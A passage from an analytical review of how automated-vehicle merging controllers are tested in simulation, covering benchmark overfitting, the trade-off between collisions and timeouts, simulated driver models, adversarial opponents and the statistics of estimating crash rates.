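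Training data can be fitted to the test too. Nguyen and colleagues describe HiP-AD's data as "optimized for B2D" (Bench2Drive). HiP-AD has a driving score of 86.8 on that benchmark, slightly above SimLingo's 85.1. On Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with routes of about two kilometres, HiP-AD scores 7 and SimLingo 22. Both models use only cameras, so the sensors don't explain the difference. Something else in HiP-AD's design might, but one would expect this pattern from a model fitted to short routes.

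Memorising the places themselves seems to be less of a problem, at least for one model. Training and test routes share towns, so Löwens and colleagues retrained DrivoR, a camera-based model, without data from two towns and tested it only in those two. Its success rate rose slightly, from 24.1% to 27.7%, a difference of about two routes. However, DrivoR scores poorly on this benchmark, and a stronger model's score might drop. On a separate CARLA test with routes averaging 12 kilometres, TFv6 scored 14.65 when its training included the test town and 4.04 when it didn't.

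A newer benchmark, Fail2Drive, addresses the problem by testing models on 100 standard routes and 100 rare ones. This seems the most useful of the remedies, because a model that has only learned the standard routes should do worse on the rare ones.

### What fixed routes make possible

Fixed routes remove a large source of noise. Two models are tested on the same road, in the same weather and with the same scripted hazard, so neither can score higher because it got easier traffic. When a car fails to merge on a given route, its developers can fix the software and test it again at the same spot. The rule-based expert's three runs were identical, which shows that a test can repeat exactly when the driver has no randomness.

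Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller, which converts a model's planned path into steering, sometimes steers towards the next navigation point instead of following the plan. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off on the ten Dev10 routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its successes from three to none, while VAD's driving score barely changed. A car with no sensors, driving at a constant 5 metres per second towards the navigation points, scored 48.57.

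The results from ten routes cast doubt on UniAD's place above VAD in the table, but ten routes are too few to correct UniAD's merging score. Testing models on the same routes makes them comparable only if the software that converts their output into steering works the same way for each model.

Papers would be more informative if they listed which of the 80 merging routes each model passed. Readers could then use McNemar's test to compare two models route by route, and could look at the results for on-ramps and parking spaces separately.

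## Controllers that wait or avoid changing lanes

On Bench2Drive, a car fails the route whether it crashes while merging or never merges, so the failure rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A collision rate does, but a car that never merges lowers it. How much this matters depends on how large a gap the controller requires and how long it will wait before moving. More cautious controllers usually have fewer collisions but complete fewer merges, and other cars can still hit a car that is waiting.

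### A method with almost no collisions

*Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) compares four ways of controlling automated vehicles in a simulation of a busy motorway on-ramp. In the system it proposes, also called Z-Merge, a roadside radio unit collects every vehicle's position and speed. The unit sends back the average speed and density of traffic on the ramp, in the merging area and on the motorway just before it, along with queue lengths. Ten times a second, each automated vehicle uses this information to decide whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or adjust its gap to the car in front.

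The vehicles are trained by reinforcement learning, with penalties for colliding or letting the time to collision drop to 1.2 seconds, but also for causing queues and lingering near the end of the acceleration lane. The weights on these penalties therefore help determine how cautious the vehicles are.

The three comparison methods control less or use less information. One controls only lane changes, and another controls only the gaps between vehicles. The third controls both but uses information only about nearby traffic. The table shows the results when 60% of the vehicles were automated and the rest imitated human drivers.

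| Method | Automated vehicles that collided | Ramp vehicles that merged without stopping or colliding | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Merge | 2.66% | 93.25% | 84 km/h |
| Lane changes only | 2.14% | 89.51% | 65 km/h |
| Gaps only | 0.07% | 59.36% | 33 km/h |
| Both, with local information | 6.21% | 82.61% | 81 km/h |

The gaps-only method's collision rate never exceeded 0.11% at any share of automated vehicles. Compared with Z-Merge, it had about 26 fewer collisions per 1,000 automated vehicles, but about 339 fewer successful merges per 1,000 ramp vehicles. Some of the vehicles counted as failures may still have joined the motorway, since a vehicle that stops counts as a failure even if it merges a few seconds later. Traffic didn't speed up as more vehicles used the gaps-only method, whereas under Z-Merge the average speed rose from 38 km/h with 5% automated vehicles to 84 km/h with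 60%.

Ibork and colleagues attribute the gaps-only method's low collision rate to the absence of lane changes. The method has no lane-change controls, so the simulator's default driving model presumably handled merges from the ramp. The results at 5% automation suggest that slow traffic is a weaker explanation. Average speeds at that level were between 34 and 38 km/h under all four methods. The gaps-only vehicles had no collisions, while between 6% and 11% of the automated vehicles under the other methods collided.

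The paper gives two sets of collision rates for the method that uses local information. In the text, the rate falls from 21.20% with 5% automated vehicles to 4.53% with 60%, and the paper concludes that more automation makes unsafe encounters rarer. In the results table, the rate barely changes, from 6.32% to 6.21%. The table is probably right, because the paper also states that Z-Merge's collision rate was up to 57.16% lower than this method's, which matches 2.66% against 6.21%. With the text's figures, the reduction would be 41% with 60% automated vehicles and 70% with 5%. A leftover drafting note, "We need to change this line", also suggests that the text was not fully updated.

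Whichever figure is correct, the success rate reported with it was 17.50% and the average speed was 35 km/h. The collision rate covers only automated vehicles, but the success rate covers every vehicle on the ramp. If the ramp had the same mix as the rest of the traffic, 95% of those vehicles had simulated human drivers. That is probably why success rates at this level were only between 8% and 18% under all four methods.

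### Fewer lane changes and fewer collisions

*Algorithmic Approaches to Enhance Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025) proposes the Minimizing Lane Change Algorithm (MLCA), which puts off any lane change that safety doesn't require. For example, a car using it wouldn't move into an emptier lane just to gain 3 km/h. The algorithm checks whether the car needs to move, whether it can wait, and whether the lane on either side is clear. If the car needs to move but can wait, the algorithm delays the lane change.

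They ran 100 simulations in SUMO, each covering 20 kilometres, and report 35% fewer lane changes and 28% fewer collisions. If every collision arose from a lane change, the risk of each lane change went up:

0.72 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.11, or about 11% more collisions per lane change.

The 28% fall is per kilometre, so it is the relevant figure for whether the same trip is now safer for a passenger. The 11% rise per lane change suggests that the car has not become better at changing lanes. The 35% figure only measures how often the car changes lanes.

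The algorithm can raise the average risk per lane change by removing optional ones, even if the car performs each manoeuvre exactly as before. A driver can put off an optional lane change until there is a large gap. The remaining lane changes are more often unavoidable, and so more likely to involve tight gaps.

The 11% also depends on the assumption about what caused the collisions. Suppose a share f of the original collisions came from lane changes, and the algorithm left the others unchanged. The risk per lane change, relative to before, is then

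(f − 0.28) ÷ (0.65 × f).

This equals 1 when f is 0.8, so each lane change became safer if lane changes caused fewer than 80% of the original collisions. At 60%, for instance, the risk per lane change fell by 18%.

The counts are too small to show whether the algorithm changed the risk of collision. Without it there were about seven collisions in 100 runs, so a 28% reduction means about two fewer. Fisher's exact test comparing seven collisions with five gives a p-value of about 0.77. With 20 lane changes per run without the algorithm and 13 with it, a rough 95% interval for the risk per lane change with the algorithm is from about a third to three and a half times the risk without it.

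The 35% is the reduction in lane changes compared with using no algorithm, although the abstract presents it as an improvement over two existing lane-change models, LC2017 and MOBIL. In the runs with three automated vehicles, the cars made about 20 lane changes with no algorithm, 14 with LC2017, 13 with MOBIL and 13 with MLCA. Abtahi and Azim report fewer collisions with MLCA than with any other model for which they give a figure. They didn't measure travel time, so their results don't show how much time the cars lost by waiting.

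### Assuming that other drivers will or won't yield

In dense traffic, how cautiously an automated vehicle drives depends heavily on how its software models other drivers. Many planners first predict where the surrounding cars will go and then look for a safe path between them. Mustafa and colleagues explain that this treats other drivers as if they would never react to the automated vehicle. If the traffic is dense enough, the planner finds no safe path and the car stays where it is, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The opposite assumption, that others will always make room, can make a car too aggressive. Human drivers often inch forward to see whether anyone lets them in.

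Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues tested these assumptions in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) and recorded collisions, timeouts and travel time separately. A car had to join a slow stream of 10 to 14 vehicles on a 150-metre lane. Some gaps were under two metres, and the car often couldn't merge unless another vehicle yielded.

Each background driver had a cooperation level between 0 and 1. The driver yielded if the merging car's expected time to the merge point was less than the driver's own expected time multiplied by that level, so a driver at level 0 never yielded. If the driver was eight seconds away and the merging car was five, a driver at level 1 would yield, because five is less than eight, but a driver at level 0.5 would not, because five is more than half of eight.

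Bouton and colleagues ran each controller in 1,000 episodes with a limit of 50 seconds. Three versions of a planner that searches through possible futures made different fixed assumptions:

- **Everyone yields.** This version reached its destination fastest of all the controllers.
- **Everyone has a cooperation level of 0.5.** Its results fell between those of the other two versions.
- **Nobody yields.** This version took the longest and had the most timeouts.

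All three had collision rates "much larger than 1%". The pessimistic assumption made the planner slow without making it safe. Bouton and colleagues don't explain why it still crashed so often. Perhaps drivers who slowed to let the car in ended up in positions the planner hadn't predicted.

Giving the same planner every driver's true cooperation level helped more than pessimistic assumptions did. With this information, it had no collisions in 1,000 episodes, but it still had a substantial number of timeouts, which Bouton and colleagues attributed to its limited computing time. Three controllers trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer timeouts. The one given only positions and speeds collided in 2% of episodes. The one given the true cooperation levels and the one that estimated them from how drivers moved each collided in about 0.6%.

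In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022), a controller that didn't consider whether drivers were willing to cooperate had to brake hard in every trial against a driver who wouldn't yield.

In the 2019 study, Bouton and colleagues accidentally produced an even more cautious controller when they trained a network in dense traffic from the start. It learned to avoid collisions by staying still on the ramp, so it never merged. They solved the problem by training the network in lighter traffic first.

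Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, again counted successes, collisions and timeouts separately. This time the car was stuck in a traffic jam behind a broken-down vehicle and had to move into the next lane. An episode counted as a success only if the car stayed in the new lane for five seconds, so a merge that caused a crash within that time did not count. If the car remained in its original lane for more than 40 seconds, the episode counted as a timeout.

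Each result came from 500 simulations. The controllers trained to change lanes succeeded in more than 90% of simulations and collided in more than 2%, so less than 8% ended in timeouts. Bouton and colleagues chose not to enforce a minimum gap for lane changes, because large gaps were so rare that the rule would have made the car fail. Hand-written rules designed for lighter traffic led to more collisions and more timeouts than the trained controllers did.

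### Plotting collisions against timeouts

Choosing between two controllers is harder when one has fewer collisions and the other has fewer timeouts. Either might be the better design, or they might be similar designs set to different levels of caution. Testing each controller at several levels of caution can distinguish these possibilities. The figures below are invented.

| Caution level | Controller C: collisions | Controller C: timeouts | Controller D: collisions | Controller D: timeouts |
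|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Medium | 3% | 10% | 1.5% | 10% |
| High | 1% | 20% | 0.5% | 20% |

Suppose controller D has at most half as many collisions as controller C at any given timeout rate. If C's developers publish only its results at high caution, and D's developers publish only its results at low caution, C will appear three times safer, with a collision rate of 1% against 3%. On a graph of collisions against timeouts, D's curve would lie below C's throughout, and anyone could pick the point on it with the balance of timeouts and collisions that suited them.

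Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) drew curves of this kind in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* for a car that had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within one kilometre. The planner gained one point for reaching the far lane and lost points for unsafe events. Sunberg and Kochenderfer varied that penalty from 0.5 to 8 points and ran 5,000 simulations at each setting.

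Cars could not crash in the simulator, so the study counted episodes in which any vehicle braked hard or slowed below 54 km/h. Counting slow vehicles is sensible because a planner could otherwise appear safe by driving very slowly on the motorway.

One planner treated each driver's behaviour as random at every moment, so it couldn't learn who was aggressive and who was timid. It could be very safe, but its success rate in reaching the far lane never exceeded 80%, whatever the penalty. Another planner assumed that every driver was average. It usually reached the far lane but caused many unsafe events. The most sophisticated planner kept estimating each driver's temperament and accounted for the uncertainty in its estimates. Compared with the two simpler planners, it typically either halved the rate of unsafe episodes or raised the success rate by half. Changing only the caution level can't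 do that, because it trades one kind of failure for the other.

On two of the curves, more caution, set by a higher penalty, led to more unsafe episodes at one point. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that the more cautious planner spent longer on the road, giving unsafe events more chances to happen. Hard braking per kilometre fell at the same points, which supports their explanation. In an invented example, a car that brakes hard 20% less often per kilometre but drives 40% further before finishing brakes hard 12% more often per episode (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12). A less cautious car can also crash less often for other reasons, as one simulated car did in a study of staged cut-ins.

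Many papers still report one setting per method. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for coordinating several automated vehicles at an on-ramp. In heavy traffic, it raised the success rate by 66%, from 18.67% to 31.00%, and cut the crash rate by 56%, each relative to the best competing method on that measure. More than two-thirds of episodes still didn't succeed, and many ended with neither a crash nor a merge. The best competing method for success may also not be the best for crashes. If one merged aggressively and the other cautiously, the two percentages don't show how much CARGO improves on either method overall.

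### The Apple test car, August 2018

On 24 August 2018, one of Apple's self-driving test cars, a Lexus, was hit from behind while waiting to merge onto the Lawrence Expressway in Sunnyvale, California. According to Apple's report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted in *Apple's secretive self-driving car program suffers first reported crash* (2018), the car was "waiting for a safe gap to complete the merge". It was moving at less than 1 mph when a Nissan Leaf hit it at about 15 mph, according to the Reuters account in Insurance Journal (2018). Both cars were damaged, but nobody was hurt.

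Some simulations can make waiting look safer than it is because the waiting car can't be hit from behind. In the 2019 merging test by Bouton and colleagues, all the other vehicles were on the main road, so none could hit the waiting car on the ramp. The motorway simulation by Sunberg and Kochenderfer ruled out crashes altogether.

Even so, the crash partly supports caution. The Leaf was closing on the Lexus at about 14 mph. If the Lexus had pulled out at the same crawl in front of a car that was doing 45 mph and didn't brake, the closing speed would have been about three times as high. The collision energy, which grows with the square of the closing speed, would have been roughly ten times as high. Waiting also leaves time for a gap to open or, in a test car like this one, for the safety driver to take over. A long wait isn't necessarily a software fault either. Gurman (2018), in *Apple Discloses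 Minor Crash Involving Self-Driving Test Vehicle*, describes the expressway as notoriously congested and hard to merge onto.

A drawback of waiting is that drivers behind may expect the car to go when it doesn't. *Apple's secretive self-driving car program suffers first reported crash* reports that rear-end collisions were common among California's automated-vehicle accidents, and that industry observers often blamed hesitant driving. That suspicion is reasonable, but the effect hasn't been measured. California had received 95 collision reports involving automated vehicles by the end of August 2018, but we can't estimate the risk of waiting from them without knowing how often test cars waited at merges and how often other drivers hit human-driven cars in the same position. Apple's spokesman declined to say whether the Leaf's driver might have been at fault.

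A simulated merge could include this risk by placing traffic behind the tested vehicle, with some drivers who look away or assume it will go. Recording where the vehicle was when time ran out would also help. A car stopped well back on the ramp still has room to accelerate and merge normally when a gap appears, but one stopped at the end of the acceleration lane has to join fast traffic from a standstill.

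## The same merge with different drivers around it

Adding traffic behind a waiting car makes a simulated merge more realistic only if the added drivers behave like real ones. Every background vehicle needs rules for when to brake, yield or move over, and changing those rules can change the collision rate even when the tested vehicle's software stays the same. In one set of simulated merges from 2024, the same trained controller failed in 1.5%, 4.8% or 44% of episodes, depending on the kind of simulated driver it met.

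### How a simulated driver decides

Most simulated drivers follow one rule for speed and another for changing lanes. A common speed rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates a car's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²].

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v is its speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s is the gap to the car ahead, and s* is the gap the driver wants. When the gap is steady or closing, the wanted gap is

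s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)),

where s₀ is the minimum gap at a standstill, T is the time gap the driver likes to keep, Δv is the closing speed, and b is a braking rate.

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second (m/s), 10 metres behind another car and closing at 4 m/s. With v₀ at 8.33 m/s, s₀ at 2 metres, T at one second, and a and b at 2.6 and 4.5 m/s², the driver wants a gap of 14.7 metres and brakes hard, at 5.2 m/s². If T is half a second instead, the driver brakes at only 2.6 m/s². How hard this driver brakes for a car that has just merged in front therefore depends heavily on the value the researcher chose for T.

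*Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (Lin, Xie and Liu, 2024) pairs IDM with SL2015, a lane-changing rule built into the SUMO simulator. At each step, SL2015 compares the safe speeds in the car's own lane and the next lane, and adds any gain from switching to a running total. If the next lane is slower, the rule halves the total. Once the total passes a threshold and the next lane has enough room, the car moves over. Simulated drivers also change lanes to follow their route or to let another car in, and they drive more aggressively after other cars have blocked them several times.

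A driver who follows these rules always knows the exact gap, reacts at once and is never distracted. The rules also work poorly in jams. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2019) found that cars using IDM and a similar lane-changing rule rarely started a lane change when the gaps between vehicles were 0.5 to 3 metres.

### One policy in three kinds of traffic

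Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three merging policies, each in a different kind of traffic, and tested every policy in all three kinds. Each policy controlled only the acceleration of a car merging from an on-ramp.

In the default traffic, background vehicles used IDM and SL2015 with standard settings. The more realistic traffic came from a simulator called LimSim, in which each vehicle near the tested one compares possible paths every half second and picks the best for safety, smoothness and speed. LimSim's speeds and following distances resemble those in recorded freeway traffic. The randomised traffic also used IDM and SL2015, but with different settings for each driver.

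An episode succeeded if the car completed it without a collision. The table gives failure rates over 1,000 episodes.

| Tested in | Policy trained in default traffic | Policy trained in LimSim traffic | Policy trained in randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | 1.5% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| LimSim traffic | 4.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Randomised traffic | 44.0% | 33.3% | 0.7% |

The policy trained in default traffic failed about three times as often in LimSim traffic as in default traffic (48 failures versus 15), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In a second test at the same traffic density, it failed in 4.1% of LimSim episodes, close to the first result.

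No kind of traffic was hardest for every policy. Default traffic was the easiest for the policy trained in it and the hardest for the policy trained among randomised drivers. The policy trained in LimSim failed nine times as often in the simpler default traffic as in LimSim. A failure rate therefore depends on both the policy and the traffic it is tested in, and more realistic traffic isn't always a harder test.

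Lin and colleagues randomised the drivers by drawing each vehicle's settings from bell curves. The preferred time gap, for example, nearly always fell between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The policy trained in this traffic had the lowest failure rate in LimSim, at 1.8%, but the policy trained in LimSim had a rate of 2.5%, and the difference could easily be chance. Training with randomised drivers also took one hour of computing, compared with 3.5 hours in LimSim. But the resulting policy had an 8.4% failure rate in default traffic, more than five times that of the policy trained there. Lin and colleagues tested only one trained policy per kind of traffic, so luck in training may account for some of these differences.

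Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a two-lane freeway, where the policy also decided when to change lanes. The policy trained in default traffic completed all 1,000 episodes in that traffic, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3%. That bound accounts for an unlucky sample of episodes but not for a change in the traffic. In LimSim traffic, the same policy failed in 1.1% of episodes, and in 33.5% when the flow rose from 0.14 to 0.20 vehicles per second. The policy trained among randomised drivers failed in no more than 0.2% of LimSim episodes at any density.

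The randomised drivers were more aggressive as well as more varied. The setting for how eagerly a driver changes lanes to gain speed defaults to 1, but Lin and colleagues let it range from 0 to 100, so a typical randomised driver had a value near 50. The freeway results therefore can't show whether the policy benefited from variety or from practice with aggressive drivers. The default traffic was also slow for a freeway, with a top speed of about 30 km/h.

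The surrounding drivers can also affect how two controllers compare. Saxena and colleagues tested lane changes in stop-and-go traffic among cooperative, mixed and aggressive drivers. A controller that predicted nearby cars' movements succeeded in 99%, 97% and 81% of episodes respectively. Their own learned policy succeeded in 85.5%, 87% and 80%, so the first controller's lead shrank from 13.5 percentage points among cooperative drivers to one among aggressive drivers. The lead also reflects an easier task, because the first controller only had to enter the new lane, while the learned policy had to stay there for five seconds. Failures included timeouts and running out of road as well as collisions.

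### Opponents with an adjustable aggressiveness

Background drivers in a simulation can also try to cause trouble. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, used reinforcement learning to train one background vehicle to obstruct the tested vehicle. The opponent could only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The main part of its reward was

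sin(α) × (reward for obstruction) + cos(α) × (reward for making progress),

where α sets the aggressiveness. The opponent earned obstruction points for slowing the tested vehicle, blocking its path or braking hard within six metres of it. Guo and colleagues used five values of α, from 9 to 81 degrees, which raised the weight on obstruction from 0.16 to 0.99. The tested vehicle used the same rule-based controller throughout.

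| Aggressiveness | Lane change: collisions | Lane change: success | Ramp merge: collisions | Ramp merge: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 20% | 58% | 8% | 92% |
| 4 | 12% | 46% | 18% | 82% |
| 5 (highest) | 80% | 34% | 16% | 84% |

The collisions that begin at setting 3 probably have a lot to do with the scoring. The opponent lost a point for a collision at settings 1 and 2 but gained a point for a collision at settings 3 to 5. Because of this reversal, the settings don't form a smooth scale from polite to pushy.

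The 80% collision rate is doubtful because it and the 34% success rate add up to 114%. Either some crashes counted as successes or one of the figures is wrong. Guo and colleagues don't give the number of test episodes, but all their rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 episodes per setting. If so, the merge had nine collisions at setting 4 and eight at setting 5, which is too close to rank them, and the true collision rate at settings 1 and 2, where none occurred, could be as high as about 6%.

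A test like this can show how much pressure a controller can take before it fails. It can't produce a crash rate for the road, because nobody knows how often real drivers behave like the opponent at setting 4. If one merge in 10,000 involved such a driver, an 18% collision rate would mean about one crash in 56,000 merges from this cause. If one merge in a million did, the rate would be about one in 5.6 million. Estimating how common such drivers are would require records of real driving.

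### A safety layer for changing traffic

A designer can add software that works out what the current traffic is like and blocks risky actions, instead of training for every kind of driver. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested such software on the merge task in Highway-Env, the simulator that Rahmani and colleagues used. Tomashevskiy doesn't mention changing the standard task, so the tested vehicle was probably on the highway rather than the ramp.

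Features such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers stayed fixed during each episode but could change before the next. Tomashevskiy varied the probability of such a change from zero to 50%. Without the safety layer, one learned controller's collision rate rose from 5.6% to 19.1% as changes became more frequent, and another's rose from 5.4% to 16.6%.

The safety layer estimates the type of traffic from the first moments of an episode and forecasts how it will change. It then makes a deliberately pessimistic prediction of how much room the car will have over the next ten or more steps. It simulates several actions and rejects any that would leave too little room. If it rejects them all, the car takes a cautious action instead, such as braking in its lane.

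Averaged over both controllers and all five rates of change, the layer cut merge collisions from 14.76% to 1.88%, a reduction of 87%. The paper's more detailed merge results average 11.76% and 0.34%, which are the figures its summary gives for highway driving. The labels were probably swapped, but the reduction is large either way. The caption also describes the detailed results as a training summary, so they may include crashes that happened while the controllers were still learning. Tomashevskiy doesn't give the number of episodes or the share of merges completed, so it isn't clear how often the car avoided a crash by not merging.

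With a 30% chance of a change between episodes, the controllers collided in 17.5% of episodes without protection and 6.7% with a fixed safety rule. Adjusting the rule to the current traffic lowered the collision rate to 2.7%, and the full system lowered it to 0.2%.

Tomashevskiy also derives an upper limit on the chance that the car comes too close to another vehicle within the next n steps:

α + nq.

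Here α is the chance that the forecast misses the true type of traffic, and q is the chance, at each step, that the car has less room than the pessimistic prediction allowed. If both are 1% and n is 10, the limit is 11%. This limit applies to coming too close, which is more common than colliding, so it doesn't contradict the much lower collision rates, but it is a much weaker guarantee than a limit at those rates would be. The layer calibrates its forecasts on recent episodes, so α could be badly wrong just after the traffic changes.

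### Merging with a person in a driving simulator

Unlike the rule-based drivers, human drivers can learn what to expect from an automated car and change how they treat it. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, put 20 people, in ten pairs, into linked driving simulators with virtual-reality headsets. One car approached on the highway and the other on a ramp. Cruise control set their speeds until the merging lane began, so that they arrived in a planned conflict. The other car was automated in half of each person's 40 trials, but the participants believed they were always facing each other. The automated car's controller chose its actions partly by predicting how the human driver would respond.

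Each condition had 200 trials. Drivers on the highway collided twice with human drivers on the ramp and five times with automated cars. Drivers on the ramp collided once with human drivers on the highway and six times with automated cars. The collision rate was about 1% for merges between two humans and 3% for merges between a human and an automated vehicle.

Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.45 for two collisions against five and 0.12 for one against six. Combining the positions gives 3 collisions in 400 trials against 11 in 400, with a p-value of about 0.055. But the combined total probably counts the human pairs twice. When two participants met, one was on the highway and the other on the ramp, so the same merge belonged to both human conditions. Ten pairs with 20 shared trials each make 200 separate merges, not 400. Comparing 3 collisions in 200 with 11 in 400 gives a p-value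 of about 0.40. The human counts are still inconsistent under this reading, because a collision between two participants should appear in both human conditions, yet one condition has two collisions and the other has one.

Scarì and colleagues correctly conclude that the automated car did not significantly increase the collision risk, but the experiment was too small to show that the risks are similar. If the true rates were 1.5% and 2.75%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,100 independent merges of each kind. The trials weren't fully independent, since one careless pair could have caused several of the crashes.

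People did look at the automated car for significantly longer, and they generally felt safe less often after merging with it. Of the 20 participants, 13 noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. One said that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Of those 13, five reported taking the initiative around the cars that drove differently, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, and seven became more cautious. An automated car's collision rate could therefore change as people get used to it, even if its software stays the same.

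The human collision rate is also high. Three collisions in 200 merges is about 12,000 times the estimated real-road rate of one crash per 800,000 lane changes. Part of the difference comes from the staged conflicts. The simulator also had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads while wearing a heavy headset, and some grew tired.

### One contact every 57 kilometres

In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 drivers, mostly university students, completed 241 drives on a simulated 12.7-kilometre motorway route. The participants simply drove along the motorway, so staged conflicts can't explain the crashes. The route had three busy sections, each with an on-ramp and an off-ramp 1.5 kilometres apart. Chen and colleagues recorded a rear-end conflict when the time to collision with the vehicle ahead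 fell to 1.5 seconds or less, excluding the 300 metres before each merge.

There were 113 conflicts, or 4.0 per 100 kilometres, and 44% of them involved contact in the simulator. That is about one contact every 57 kilometres. At that rate, a person who drove 15,000 kilometres a year would hit another vehicle about 260 times, or five times a week. The typical conflict had a closing speed of about 45 km/h, so many of these contacts would be serious crashes on a real road.

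For comparison, Wang's crash totals and the national mileage imply about one police-reported crash of any kind per 830,000 kilometres in the United States. Even if police recorded only one crash in ten, the simulator's rate would be more than 1,000 times higher. The route explains some of the difference, since 100 of the 113 conflicts happened in the three ramp sections, which made up about a third of its length. But real motorways also have busy ramps, and drivers there hit the car in front far less often than once every few trips.

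The most likely explanation is that people drive differently in a simulator, where a crash doesn't hurt and the seat doesn't move when the driver brakes. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulator drivers braked less, responded more slowly and were less sensitive to closing speed than drivers in recorded traffic. Those differences fit conflicts in which people came up quickly behind a slower vehicle. Headsets are also known to make distances look about a quarter shorter, but that should have made drivers leave more room, so it probably didn't cause the contacts.

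A simulator has absolute validity if its values match those on the road, and relative validity if differences between conditions match in direction and rough size. The participants' rate of one contact every 57 kilometres rules out absolute validity for crash rates. An automated car that collided once every 1,000 kilometres in this simulator would crash far less often than the participants but still be far too dangerous for public roads.

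Relative comparisons are safer, but they can also mislead. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of automated trucks in the traffic from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars and now followed trucks more often, not because they had become more careful in general. Earlier studies on real roads found that people followed light trucks and vans *more* closely than cars, so the effect could be reversed outside the simulator. The conflict rate didn't change noticeably with the share of trucks.

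Chen and colleagues also fitted IDM to 56 of the drivers. At motorway speed, the time gap they settled into ranged from 1.0 seconds at the 10th percentile to 2.4 seconds at the 90th. The drivers in Lin and colleagues' randomised traffic were deliberately varied, but their preferred time gap ranged only from about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds between the same percentiles. They varied less than the 56 people did, even though most of those people were students at one university.

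## Estimating a road crash rate from staged cut-ins

A simulated crash rate can apply to the road only if the simulated drivers do dangerous things as often as real ones do. Researchers at the University of Michigan have tried to meet that condition with naturalistic traffic, in which simulated drivers behave according to frequencies recorded from real ones. Crashes in such traffic are about as rare as on the road, so the researchers stage dangerous moments much more often than they would occur and then correct the crash rate to account for this. In 2021, one of their simulated cars crashed in 4.6% of tests, which corresponded to one crash per 1.54 million miles after the correction.

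### Turning recorded cut-ins into random ones

Zhao and colleagues tested how a car handles a slower vehicle cutting in ahead of it. They took the cut-ins that 98 instrumented cars recorded around Ann Arbor and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They described each one by the other vehicle's speed, the gap behind that vehicle, and the time to collision, all at the moment the vehicle was halfway across the lane marking.

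Zhao and colleagues drew the speeds directly from the recordings and fitted smooth curves to the reciprocals 1/gap and 1/(time to collision). A dangerous cut-in has a small gap or a short time to collision, so its reciprocal is large and falls in the right-hand tail of the curve. A Pareto distribution, whose tail thins out slowly, suited the gaps. For time to collision, a Pareto and an exponential distribution fitted almost equally well, and they chose the simpler exponential.

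To create a new cut-in, the computer draws the other vehicle's speed, the gap and the time to collision. Dividing the gap by the time to collision gives the closing speed. If the other vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap is 15 metres and the time to collision is 3 seconds, the closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the tested car must be travelling at 25 metres per second.

The tested car used adaptive cruise control to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead in normal driving. When the time to collision fell below a threshold that varied with speed, an emergency braking system modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60 took over. The car could not steer to avoid a crash. Zhao and colleagues warn that their braking model may not represent production systems well, so the results demonstrate the method but do not establish how safe the Volvo is.

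### How many random cut-ins a plain test needs

Let γ be the probability that a closing cut-in ends in a crash. In a plain test of n random cut-ins, the confidence interval around the crash rate extends z × √(γ(1 − γ)/n) to either side, where z is 1.28 for 80% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. If the interval may extend no further than a fraction β of γ itself, then

z × √(γ(1 − γ)/n) ≤ βγ.

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

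n ≥ (z²/β²) × (1 − γ)/γ.

Zhao and colleagues used 80% confidence and a β of 0.2, which makes z²/β² about 41. When γ is tiny, (1 − γ)/γ is almost exactly 1/γ, so n is about 41/γ. The test therefore has to continue until it has produced about 41 crashes.

They calculated that this car would need 47.1 million miles of ordinary driving. The Ann Arbor cars met one closing cut-in every 7.64 miles, so that distance would include about 6.2 million of them. Dividing 41 by 6.2 million gives a crash probability of about 7 in a million, or one crash in 150,000 closing cut-ins.

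That is one crash per 1.15 million miles, about five times the per-mile rate of reported human lane-change crashes, though the simulated rate includes every contact. The estimate is also uncertain, because an 80% interval misses the true value one time in five. Raising the confidence to 95% would take 96 crashes and 110 million miles.

### Staging danger and weighting it back

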